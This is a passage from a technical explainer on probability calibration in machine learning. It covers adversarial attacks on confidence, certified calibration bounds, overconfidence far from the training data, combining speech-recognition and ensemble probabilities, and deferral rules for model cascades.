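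A broadly trained model can be better calibrated on some kinds of images than on others. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies models that classify an image by matching it to the names of the classes. One such model, with no task-specific training, had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.4% over ten tasks, with 1.6% on a set of everyday objects and 9.1% on satellite images. The paper also proposes a correction for models adapted to a task and reports that it still works on four natural variants of ImageNet.

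### Why calibration gives no protection against attack

In all these experiments, nobody chose the changes to make the network fail, as an attacker would. Let F(x) be the class that the network gives to image x, c(x) its confidence and y the right class. The earlier definition of calibration is then a condition on images drawn from some population D:

P(F(x) = y | c(x) = p) = p for every p, with (x, y) drawn from D

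Robustness is a condition on the surroundings of a single image. The network is robust at x, up to size ε, if

F(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is a change to the pixels and ‖δ‖ is its size, often the largest change to any one colour value. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images from D at which the network is robust. It is also an average, but of worst cases. The altered images x + δ have practically no probability under D, so a network can misclassify all of them without affecting its ECE.

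Model B, the invented classifier that is right on 800 of 1,000 inputs and always gives confidence 0.80, may be perfectly calibrated and still have a robust accuracy of zero. If an attacker can flip all 800 right answers without changing the confidence, the system receives 1,000 wrong answers, each with the usual confidence of 0.80.

A robust but poorly calibrated network is just as easy to construct. Temperature scaling leaves every predicted class unchanged, so robust accuracy is the same at every temperature. With a temperature of 0.01, a robust network would give nearly every answer a confidence close to 1, and its ECE would be about equal to its error rate.

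Tests can overestimate the robustness of an extremely miscalibrated network. Many attacks search for a harmful alteration by following the slope of the network's loss. If confidence is practically 1 everywhere, the slope is practically zero and the search stalls, although harmful alterations still exist. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) demonstrates this with text classifiers. Ordinary temperature scaling sharply lowered the measured robustness of overconfident models, including some that had been trained to be robust. It did not correct the inflated scores of extremely underconfident models. Evaluators should therefore try several temperatures before they trust a good robustness score.

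Successful attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce confident errors. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. In adversarial training, the training set includes attacked images with their correct labels. They used small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a standard attack with full access to the network. Under this attack, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A system that defers to a doctor when confidence is low would then accept many wrong answers and send correct ones to the doctor.

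### Attacks that change only the confidence

An attacker can also make a network's confidence misleading. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered ImageNet pictures slightly so that a network became less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones. Every predicted class stayed the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack.

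The damage an attack does to a classifier's confidence can be measured by the error rate among the answers the system keeps, averaged over all levels of coverage (the share of answers kept). For a ResNet that was right on 76% of the pictures, an attack without access to the network's internals raised this average from 7.0% to 45.7%. Keeping answers at random would have given 24%, so selecting them by confidence had become worse than selecting at random. When the attack had full access to another network, EfficientNet, nearly all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong.

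Networks built to defer were also vulnerable to attack. SelectiveNet has a separate output trained to decide which inputs to decline. One version answered about 65% of the CIFAR-10 images and was wrong on 0.12% of those. Under attack, the error rate on the images it would have answered rose to about 8%, while its accuracy on all the images was still 94.8%.

These attacks are limited in practice because the attacker must know which answers are right, or have another accurate model that can stand in for that knowledge. Galil and El-Yaniv point out that some attackers would not care whether the answers are right. For example, someone who wanted to ruin a lender could raise the confidence of every decision to approve a loan.

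Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, worked out how bad the calibration can get. Take a classifier with accuracy q and K classes. The worst outcome gives wrong answers a confidence of 1, a gap of 1, and right answers the lowest confidence that the top class can have, 1/K, a gap of 1 − 1/K. The ECE is then

(1 − q) + q(1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

For a network with 100 classes and an accuracy of 88%, an attack could in theory raise the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.99. The actual attacks did not reach this limit, but they raised the ECE of a ResNet with that accuracy from 0.052 to 0.606 on CIFAR-100, and that of a network that recognised 97% of German traffic signs from 0.019 to 0.419. Attacks that only raised confidence had much less effect, because these networks were usually right and already confident. On the traffic signs, they increased ECE only to 0.029.

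Temperature scaling did not protect against the attack. It lowered the ResNet's ECE on unmodified CIFAR-100 images to 0.034, but the ECE after the attack was 0.643, slightly higher than without temperature scaling. The attacks on confidence were also harder to detect than ordinary attacks. One detector had an AUROC of 1.00 against ordinary attacks but 0.72 against the most damaging attack on confidence.

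The defence with the best overall results raises low confidence scores into a narrow high range, on the assumption that an accurate network should usually be confident. It reduced the ECE after the attack to 0.218 on CIFAR-100 and 0.097 on the traffic signs. This brings average confidence closer to the accuracy of a network that is usually right, but if an attack has given wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, the defence does not restore the order. It is therefore of limited use to a system that defers low-confidence cases.

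Ensembles also held up better here, although Galil and El-Yaniv's attack still seriously degraded them. For an ensemble of five ResNets, the paper's measure of average error rose from 6.4% to 38.1% when the attacker could develop the attack on similar networks, and to 29.1% when the attacker had only networks of other designs.

### A worst-case guarantee for calibration

Ordinary ECE measures an average, so a guarantee against attack needs a different quantity. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) defines the *certified calibration error* as the largest ECE that an attacker could cause by altering each test image by at most a fixed amount. The paper builds on *certified* classifiers, which provably keep the same predicted class under any alteration up to a certain size. Such a classifier can be made by running a network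 on many noisy copies of an image and combining the results. This method also gives a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence that an attacker can produce.

The worst Brier score follows directly from these limits. An attacker can do no more than push each right answer down to its l and each wrong answer up to its u:

worst Brier = (1/n) · [Σ over right answers (1 − lᵢ)² + Σ over wrong answers uᵢ²]

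Suppose a network gives every answer a confidence of 0.90, is right on 90% of them, and an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 0.70 and 0.97. The network's Brier score is 0.090 without an attack, and an attack can raise it to at most 0.175. The worst ECE is harder to find because changing the confidences can also move answers from one bin to another, so Emde and colleagues approximate it numerically.

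The guarantee addresses a weakness that the same paper demonstrates on ImageNet, where altering images by at most 2/255 of the colour range raised a ResNet's ECE from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted class. The paper also describes how an attacker could exploit safeguards. If a bank monitors a model's calibration and withdraws the model when calibration deteriorates, someone can force a withdrawal by attacking confidence alone.

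### Whether adversarial training improves calibration

Grabinski and colleagues define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, so a network can improve on their measure by being less confident about everything. Their study's title suggests that adversarial training reduces overconfidence, but they note that adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated on ordinary images.

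Emde and colleagues found that adversarial training worsened calibration. It raised ECE from 3.1% to 20.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.7% to 9.0% on ImageNet. The adversarially trained networks were evidently underconfident, because an attack that raised confidence in their answers lowered their ECE to 11.9% on CIFAR-10 and 0.9% on ImageNet. A temperature below 1 might therefore correct much of the error on ordinary images.

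On CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues tested three networks from a public ranking of robust models. Their ECEs were already between 0.14 and 0.19 before the attack, but rose only to between 0.21 and 0.25 under it, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary ResNet. Their accuracy was below 70%, against 88% for the ResNet. The researchers also applied adversarial training to a ResNet themselves. Its ECE was only 0.035 before the attack, so such training does not always cause poor calibration, but it still reached 0.431 under attack. Galil and El-Yaniv likewise found that standard adversarial training gave no significant protection against their attack.

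Evidence is mixed on whether training directly on attacks against confidence helps protect against them. Emde and colleagues report that it can improve their guaranteed bounds. Obadinma and colleagues found that, on all three data sets they tested, a ResNet trained this way was worse calibrated after the attack than one given standard adversarial training.

The benefit of adversarial training depends heavily on whether the attack resembles those used in training. Grabinski and colleagues could use the confidence of adversarially trained networks, but not of ordinary ones, to separate right answers from wrong ones under an attack with full access to the network. The two kinds of network did about equally well under an attack that tries random alterations and on unaltered images. The researchers suspect that the adversarially trained networks had overfitted to the attacks used in training.

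### High confidence far from the training data

Some inputs belong to none of the network's classes, such as a photograph of a house given to a classifier of skin lesions. Every answer is then wrong, so the calibrated confidence would be 0. A softmax over K classes cannot produce this, because its largest probability is always at least 1/K. The best possible result is a confidence near 1/K, which the system can use as a signal to defer.

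Many networks are poorly calibrated on inputs unlike their training data. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and showed them images of letters, and most of the methods gave answers with high confidence. In another test, they mixed DNA from ten groups of bacteria in the training data with DNA from 60 groups that were not. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

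Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such predictions result from the design of a common type of network. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class's score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input by an ever larger number eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each score changes linearly with that number, and the gap between any two scores grows without limit unless they change at the same rate.

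Suppose the scores of two classes are 2α + 1 and α + 3. At α = 1 the scores are 3 and 4, and the classifier picks the second class with confidence 0.73. At α = 10 they are 21 and 13, and it picks the first class with confidence 0.9997, even though the training data may contain nothing to support that answer. Temperature scaling only moves the problem to larger values of α. With a temperature of 5, confidence at α = 10 is 0.83, but at α = 50 it is again above 0.999.

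The theorem does not directly apply to images, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit and colour values are bounded. It does show that a correction applied only to the output cannot give a general guarantee of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Other designs, such as radial basis function networks, can give this guarantee. In these networks, each score depends on the distance to the training examples, and confidence approaches 1/K, where K is the number of classes, as that distance grows.

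Hein and colleagues therefore filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. As in adversarial training, they searched near each noise image for the altered version that produced the highest confidence, then trained the network to lower that confidence. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with about the same test error on the original task. In some cases it also reduced confidence on adversarial images. Although the search technique comes from robustness research, the method is meant to lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs and does not make the network's answers harder to change.

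### The three properties compared

| | Generalisation | Calibration | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of answers that are right | Agreement between confidence and the share of right answers | Share of answers that stay right under the worst permitted alteration |
| Over which inputs | New inputs from a stated population | Groups of inputs from a stated population that receive similar confidence | All inputs within a fixed distance of each test input |
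| How to test it | Accuracy on held-out data, and on data from other places or equipment | ECE and reliability diagrams on the same kinds of data | Accuracy under strong attacks, or a mathematical proof |
| What a good score leaves open | Which answers are wrong, and whether confidence gives any warning of them | Whether the model is accurate, whether it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and what happens on other data or under attack | Whether confidence is right, even without an attack, and what larger or different alterations would do |

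## Multiplying and averaging the probabilities of several models

Some systems combine several models by a fixed formula. Speech recognisers multiply the probabilities from two models, and ensembles average those from many. Each formula assumes something about how the models' errors are related, and calibrating each model separately does not make that assumption true.

### Multiplying probabilities in speech recognition

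Suppose a recording contains a word that could be either of two similar-sounding words, A and B. An acoustic network estimates the word from the sound, and a language model estimates it from the words that came before. Let w be the word, s the sound and c the preceding words. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | s, c) ∝ P(s | w, c) · P(w | c)

where ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1". The independence assumption is that, for a given word, the sound does not depend on the preceding words, so P(s | w, c) = P(s | w). This is only roughly true, because people pronounce predictable words less carefully. The acoustic network estimates P(w | s) rather than P(s | w), but a second use of Bayes' rule shows that P(s | w) is proportional to P(w | s)/P(w). The result is

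P(w | s, c) ∝ P(w | s) · P(w | c) / P(w)

P(w) is how common the word is overall. If A and B are equally common, P(w) cancels, and the system only needs to multiply the two models' probabilities.

Suppose the acoustic network gives A 99% and B 1%, while the language model gives A 10% and B 90%. The products are 0.099 and 0.009, so the system chooses A with probability 92%. But suppose the acoustic network is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 99%. With the calibrated values of 80% and 20%, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the system chooses B with probability 69%. The acoustic network's answer is A either way, so a test of its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

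### The weight on the language model

The effect of overconfidence is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, because multiplying probabilities adds their log-odds. The acoustic network's log-odds are ln(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 before calibration and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 after it, and the language model's are −2.20. Multiplying the acoustic network's raw log-odds by a weight of about 0.30 gives the calibrated value. With two classes, this is the same as temperature scaling with T = 3.3.

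Engineers usually put the weight on the language model instead and choose the value that gives the fewest errors on held-out recordings. An influential early system of this kind was *Deep Speech* (Hannun and colleagues, 2014). Its successor, *Deep Speech 2* (2015), scores a transcript y of a recording x by

Q(y) = log p(y | x) + α log p_LM(y) + β · (number of words in y)

The first term comes from the acoustic network and the second from the language model. The weight α sets the language model's relative influence, and β favours longer transcripts. If β is 0, only the ratio of the first two weights affects which transcript is selected, so α = 3.3 selects the same transcript as a weight of 0.30 on the acoustic network and 1 on the language model. In the example, any α above 2.1 selects B.

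This method is called shallow fusion, and the survey *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2023) describes it as the most popular way to add a language model to a trained recogniser. Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues still use it in *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026), and find the weights by trying a grid of values on held-out recordings. For one type of recogniser, they also subtract from the score a weighted estimate of how common each sound label is, which corresponds to dividing by P(w) in the formula above.

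The same paper tests how well this tuning makes up for a badly scaled component. The researchers set the language model's temperature to values between 0.5 and 2 and re-tuned the weights each time. They measured the quality of the language model's probabilities by perplexity, the exponential of its average log loss per token, where lower is better. On one set of recordings, perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, while the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, ranged only from 3.71% to 3.87%. The temperature with the lowest perplexity did not give the fewest errors. If miscalibration is only a matter of scale, tuning the whole system can replace calibrating the component.

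### When tuning the system is not enough

A single weight fails when overconfidence varies between inputs. Suppose that when the acoustic network's confidence is 0.99, it is right 99% of the time in quiet recordings but only 80% of the time in noisy ones. If the language model gives A a probability of 10%, the best choice is A in a quiet recording and B in a noisy one. Both models give the same outputs in the two cases, so a system with one fixed weight must choose wrongly in one of them. A single temperature has the same limitation, so the engineer would need a weight or temperature that depends on the noise.

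The same error occurs when engineers replace the acoustic network with a calibrated one but keep the old weight. The system then treats a justified confidence of 99% as 80% and chooses B, although A has a probability of 92%. The weight is tuned for a particular pair of models, so engineers have to refit it when either one changes.

Overconfidence can also interfere with the search for the best transcript. A recogniser cannot compare every possible transcript, so it usually uses beam search, which builds transcripts step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. In *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models*, Chorowski and Jaitly (2016) studied a recogniser that wrote one letter at a time. Its scores fell sharply whenever a transcript departed from the network's best guess, which made them hard to balance against the language model's scores.

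Their experiments also show that a weight and a temperature are not always interchangeable. Without a language model, multiplying all the scores by a constant cannot change which transcript scores highest. But raising the temperature improved the transcripts, as long as the researchers kept the search from stopping too early. A temperature changes the probabilities at each letter separately, so it can change how whole transcripts rank.

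Chorowski and Jaitly then trained the network with label smoothing. With a language model, the word error rate fell from 8.9% to 6.7%, even though they had also tuned the search settings for the original network. Lower confidence may not explain all of this improvement, because label smoothing also made the network better at predicting the next letter.

Tuning can lead to the right choice with the wrong confidence. With α = 3.3, the system in the example correctly chooses B, but its combined score implies a probability of 93% instead of the correct 69%. An engineer who tunes only for word errors would not notice the difference. It matters if the transcript goes to a program that asks the speaker to repeat doubtful words.

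*Confidence Estimation for Attention-based Sequence-to-sequence Models for Speech Recognition* (2020) reports that adding a language model to a recogniser reduced its errors but made its confidence less useful. The word error rate fell from 7.5% to 6.8% on one test set and from 21.6% to 19.8% on a harder one. The paper scored the softmax confidence by normalised cross-entropy, which is 1 for perfect confidence and 0 for confidence no more informative than the overall accuracy. This score fell from 0.269 to 0.103 on the first set and from 0.195 to 0.109 on the second. Discrimination hardly changed, so calibration presumably worsened. A separate small network, trained to estimate whether each word was right and given the language model's probability, scored 0.337 and 0.263 on the two sets.

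### When the two models share information

The product rule counts the evidence from each model once. However, modern recognisers also learn from their transcripts which sentences are likely, so they contain an *internal* language model. *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) expresses this by splitting the recogniser's output into two factors:

P(y | x) = P_acoustic(x | y) · P_internal(y) / P(x)

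Adding an external language model to this score counts the evidence from language twice. Changing α does not help separate the two, because it adjusts only the external model's influence. A common remedy is to estimate the internal model's score and subtract it:

log P(y | x) + λ log P_LM(y) − γ log P_internal(y)

When λ = γ = 1, this is the earlier formula from Bayes' rule, with the internal language model as P(w). In practice, engineers tune both weights.

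Chorowski and Jaitly tried this correction in 2016, estimating the internal model by replacing the encoded speech with a constant input, but found no consistent gain. *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion in End-To-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) uses a related correction and reports consistent gains over shallow fusion, including when a recogniser trained on YouTube speech transcribed voice searches. The internal model does most harm when the setting changes like this, because it assigns higher probability to phrases typical of the old setting.

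Zeineldeen and colleagues measured how much the correction increases the benefit of a better external model. Halving the external model's perplexity reduced word errors by about 12% without the correction and about 18% with it. These figures apply to external models with a perplexity below about 100. Above that, the external model's quality hardly affected the word error rate. The internal model had a perplexity of 110, so external models that were no better than it evidently helped little.

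In another experiment, Zeineldeen and colleagues limited how much sound the recogniser could use at a time. Adding a language model reduced the word error rate by 22% with the full recording (from 5.00% to 3.88%) and by 56% with windows of 0.3 seconds (from 40.83% to 18.05%). Short windows give the recogniser less useful sound, but they may also weaken its internal language model, which would make the two models' evidence overlap less.

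### Averaging probabilities

Averaging makes a different error when models have separate evidence. Suppose two calibrated models predict whether an event will happen, and the event happens half the time. Each model gives it a probability of either 80% or 20%, and is therefore right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 640 of 1,000 cases, both are wrong in 40 and they disagree in 320. When both give 80%, the event therefore happens in 640/680, or 94%, of cases. The average is still 80%, while the product rule correctly gives

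0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

If the second model is a copy of the first, their agreement adds no evidence, so the average of 80% is right and the product is overconfident by 14 percentage points. Between these extremes, the second model might copy the first model half of the time and predict independently otherwise.

| Relation between the models | Share of cases in which they agree | Average when they agree | Product when they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
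|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Half copied | 84% | 80% | 94% | 86% |
| Copies | 100% | 80% | 94% | 80% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated in every row, so an engineer cannot decide which rule to use from their calibration or from the two probabilities in a single case. The engineer needs a record of how often both models are right in the same case.

According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011), the theoretically optimal strategy is to combine the evidence behind the forecasts and make a new forecast from all of it, but this is seldom feasible. The data may be too extensive or confidential, and human experts often cannot say exactly what their opinions are based on.

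### Why averaging spoils calibration

The average is underconfident even when the models are not independent. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of two or more calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated if each has some weight and the forecasts differ at least some of the time.

A short proof for two equally weighted forecasts uses a quantity from Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, let p be the forecast, and let E stand for the average over all cases. Define

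D(p) = E[(y − p)²] − E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is the Brier score. The second is what the Brier score would be if p were calibrated, because an event with probability p has an average squared error of p(1 − p). D is therefore 0 for every calibrated forecast. Expanding the squares gives, for two forecasts p and q,

D((p + q)/2) = ½D(p) + ½D(q) − ½E[(p − q)²]

If p and q are calibrated, the first two terms are 0. The last term is negative if p and q ever differ, so D is negative and the average forecast cannot be calibrated. A negative D means the squared error is smaller than the average forecast implies, so that forecast is underconfident overall. The effect grows as p and q differ more. In the independent example, they differ by 0.6 in 32% of cases, so D is −½ × 0.32 × 0.36 = −0.058.

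Averaging can still be worthwhile, although the average loses the calibration that both models had. In the example, averaging improves the Brier score from 0.160 for each model alone to 0.131. Multiplying the probabilities, which is correct for independent models, improves the score further to 0.118.

Gneiting and Ranjan extend the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as temperature, where averaging makes the predicted range too wide if the individual ranges have the right width. Averaging often works well in practice because many forecasters give ranges that are too narrow, and averaging widens them.

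Changing the weights cannot solve the problem in the example, because any weighted average of 80% and 80% is 80%. Ranjan and Gneiting therefore propose the *beta-transformed linear pool*. It first averages the forecasts and then applies a curve:

p* = H(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …)

H is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two parameters. The method fits these parameters and the weights to past outcomes. If both parameters are 1, H leaves the average unchanged, which is correct for models that are copies of each other. If both are 3, H(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵, which turns 80% into 94%, leaves 50% unchanged and turns 20% into 6%, almost exactly the right correction for the independent models.

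Another solution is to average the log-odds and multiply the result by a fitted number *a*. With two models, *a* = 1 leaves the 80% unchanged, *a* = 2 is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and the half-copied models need about 1.3. A comment in the forum discussion *Aggregating forecasts* describes a paper that tested this method on real forecasts. The best value of *a* was between 1.16 and 3.92, and the method had a lower Brier score than the mean, the median or the beta-transformed pool. A value above 1 suggests that the forecasters had partly separate information.

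Simple averaging is still the usual practice. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls it the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts, although it proposes an alternative. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research, mostly on forecasts of single values rather than probabilities, and concludes that equal weights are hard to beat. More elaborate schemes have to estimate their weights from limited data. The review also warns that models trained in similar ways on overlapping data rarely make errors that cancel out. Adding a tenth model of the same kind may therefore help little.

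### Ensembles of neural networks

Neural ensembles show the same effect. Rahaman and Thiery usually combined 30 networks trained separately on small sets of images. Averaging consistently lowered confidence, which improved calibration when the networks were overconfident and worsened it when they were already calibrated or underconfident. They repeated the comparison on the full CIFAR-100 training set of 50,000 images. The table gives the results, including a Brier score that sums the squared errors over all classes.

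| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8 | 9.8 | 0.411 |
| Average of uncorrected networks | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each with its own temperature | 70.8 | 2.1 | 0.396 |
| Average of these corrected networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.331 |
| Average of uncorrected networks, then one temperature | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.303 |

Calibrating every network before averaging gave the worst ECE in the table. Rahaman and Thiery therefore recommend averaging first and then fitting a single temperature to the result. This temperature was below 1 in all their experiments, so it raised confidence. In the example with two independent models, a temperature of 0.5 would turn the average of 80% into the correct 94%.

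Averaging more networks can worsen calibration. With only 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10, the ECE was 7.3% for a single network, 12.4% for an average of four and 13.9% for an average of 15, although the Brier score improved from 0.464 to 0.432. Fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ECE of the 15 networks to 3.2% and their Brier score to 0.406. The researchers had only 50 held-out images for fitting the temperature, too few for the more flexible vector and matrix scaling.

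These results do not contradict the good calibration of ensembles on distorted images, where single networks are usually overconfident and benefit from lower confidence.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, explain why an ensemble that is more accurate than its calibrated members cannot itself be calibrated. Each member gives its own top class at least as much probability as it gives the class the ensemble chooses, so the ensemble's average confidence cannot exceed its members'. If the members' average confidence equals their average accuracy, and the ensemble is more accurate than they are, the ensemble must be underconfident.

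The table above illustrates this limit. The corrected networks were right 70.8% of the time and had an ECE of 2.1%, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%. The ensemble's average confidence could not exceed 72.9% either, but its accuracy was 78.4%, so its ECE had to be at least 5.5%. The measured ECE was 13.2%.

Wu and Gales call a model *globally* calibrated over all labels if the average probability it gives each class, taken over all inputs, equals the frequency of that class. They also prove that an ensemble has this property if every member does, which at first seems to contradict the theorem of Ranjan and Gneiting. The result holds because if each member gives a class an average probability of, for example, 30%, the average over the members is also 30%.

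The two results are compatible because global calibration is a much weaker condition. It requires only that the mean forecast match the overall frequency of the event, not that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. In the example with two independent models, the event happens half the time and the averaged forecast has a mean of 50%, so it is globally calibrated. Yet when the averaged forecast is 80%, the event happens 94% of the time. A forecaster who tossed a coin to choose between 80% and 20% would also be globally calibrated, although the event would happen half the time after either forecast. Averaging preserves global calibration, but this does not make an individual probability reliable enough for a decision threshold.

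On CIFAR-100, Wu and Gales found that the calibration error of an averaged ensemble depended on the networks in it. Fitting a temperature after averaging reduced the ECE of an ensemble of LeNets from 11.6% to 2.2%, and that of an ensemble of ResNets from 3.2% to 1.8%. An ensemble of DenseNets, another convolutional design, had an ECE of 1.6% before and after the correction. The members' overconfidence and the effect of averaging had apparently cancelled out, which an engineer could not have assumed in advance.

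They also fitted a separate temperature to each member before averaging, but chose the temperatures to minimise the error of the ensemble. This worked nearly as well as correcting the average. Rahaman and Thiery similarly found that one shared temperature worked if they fitted it to the averaged output. Fitting it this way left the individual networks slightly overconfident. A correction can therefore come before the averaging, as long as the engineer fits it to the averaged output.

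*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) reports the same problem outside image classification, in ensembles that forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. The ensembles were still well calibrated, but their ECE was worse than that of almost all their members. Temperature scaling after averaging brought their ECE into the members' range. After correction of both the ensembles and their members, the ensembles also no longer had worse Brier scores than their members on short-range forecasts.

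*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) points out that a temperature applied after averaging never changes the ensemble's answer, while temperatures applied before averaging can. Keeping the answer is convenient if the members are similar, but it can preserve a mistake if one member is much more overconfident than the others. Suppose one network gives A 99% and two others each give A 40% and B 60%. The average for A is 60%, so the ensemble chooses A. If the first network is right only 65% of the time at that confidence, correcting its 99% to 65% lowers the average to 48%, and the ensemble chooses B, whereas a temperature applied to the original average would leave the answer at A.

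Averaging logits instead of probabilities still gives an overconfident network more influence, because its logits are larger. It is equivalent to raising each network's probabilities to the power 1/n, where n is the number of networks, then multiplying them together and rescaling the results to sum to 1. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with committees of image models, averaging logits was only marginally better than averaging probabilities.

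For an ensemble of unequal models, it therefore makes sense to calibrate both the members and their combined output. Wu and Gales did this with four network designs, each represented by a calibrated ensemble of ten networks. They fitted the weights to held-out data, which gave LeNet, the least accurate design, a weight of 0.02 and ResNet, the most accurate, 0.49. The combination classified 83.8% of the images correctly. Its ECE was 2.2% even though each part was already calibrated, and applying a final temperature reduced it to 1.2%.

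## A small model that passes hard inputs to a larger one

A *cascade* uses less computation than an ensemble, which runs all its models on every input. It runs a small model first and calls a larger one only when the small one seems likely to be wrong. Usually the system returns the small model's answer if that model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise passes the input to the larger one.

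A cascade can also cost more than the large model alone, because the small model runs on every input. If the models cost c₁ and c₂ per input and the small model keeps a share k of the inputs, the average cost is c₁ + (1 − k)c₂. This is below c₂ only if k > c₁/c₂. In an example from *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026), the small model costs 1 and the large one 2.7. If the small model keeps 80% of the inputs, the average cost is 1.54, a saving of 43%. If it keeps fewer than 37%, using the large model alone is cheaper.

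### The best deferral rule

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for two given models. Let η₁(x) and η₂(x) be the probabilities that the small and the large model are right on input x. Let c be the cost of calling the large model, measured in wrong answers, so that c = 0.05 means that 20 calls are worth one avoided error. The expected losses on x are

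keep: 1 − η₁(x)

defer: 1 − η₂(x) + c

Deferring is therefore better when

η₂(x) − η₁(x) > c

This rule makes the choice with the lower loss on every input, so no other rule can have a lower total loss. An engineer with a fixed number of calls instead of a price can defer the inputs with the largest η₂ − η₁ first, until the calls run out. With more than two models, the best choice for each input is the model with the lowest sum of error probability and cost.

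A confidence rule uses only the small model's confidence to decide which inputs to defer. Suppose a system receives 100 inputs of type X, on which the small model is right 55% of the time and the large model 56%, and 100 of type Y, on which the small model is right 70% of the time and the large model 98%. The system can defer 100 inputs. With no deferral it would get 125 right. The confidence rule defers the X inputs, where the small model's confidence is lower, and gets 126 right. The best rule defers the Y inputs and gets 153 right. The small model may be perfectly calibrated here, but its confidence doesn't measure how much the large model would help.

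Jitkrittum and colleagues also prove that if ranking inputs by η₁ gives the same order as ranking them by η₁ − η₂, a threshold on η₁ is as good as the best rule at every deferral rate. The two orders match when the large model is equally likely to be right on all inputs. They can also match when the same inputs are hard for both models. For example, if the large model would correct half of the small model's errors at every level of η₁, its advantage is (1 − η₁)/2, which is greatest where η₁ is lowest. The orders differ for X and Y because the large model helps least on the harder type.

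### Where confidence alone fails

A cascade cannot run the large model to find η₂, since its purpose is to avoid that call. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a tiny network to predict, from the small model's output, whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. They compared this learned rule with a confidence threshold in three settings where the lemma's condition is likely to fail.

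In one setting, the small model was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, while the large model was a dog specialist, trained on every image from 119 dog classes and a varying share of the other images. When the large model was trained on all the other images, the confidence rule did about as well as the alternatives. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, the confidence rule deferred many images that the large model classified poorly, and the learned rule did better by deferring mainly dogs. Comparing the two models' softmax confidences can mislead here even if the system runs both, because a model trained only on dogs may be highly confident about a picture of something else.

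Noisy labels also lead to wasted calls to the larger model. The researchers gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. Neither model could learn these classes, so the small model's confidence was low but deferring did not help. The learned rule left such images with the small model and used the calls for other images, which made the cascade more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates.

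To test distribution shift, both models were trained on versions of CIFAR-100 in which only 50 or 25 classes had the full 500 images and the rest had 50 each. The test set had the same number of images from every class. The larger network did better on the rare classes, and the learned rule gained accuracy by deferring images from those classes to it.

In the dog experiment, one learned rule overfitted badly when the specialist had seen 8% of the other images, although the network making the decision had only two small hidden layers. Warren and Dras (2025), in *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, consider the gains in these image experiments small. They instead train a tiny language model to estimate the large model's confidence from the question alone, and combine this estimate with signals from the small model's internal layers. On multiple-choice questions, with LLaMA-2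 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, this reduced calls to the larger model by up to 42.5%. Part of the improvement came from the internal signals, which also helped without the estimate.

### Whether a cascade needs calibrated confidence

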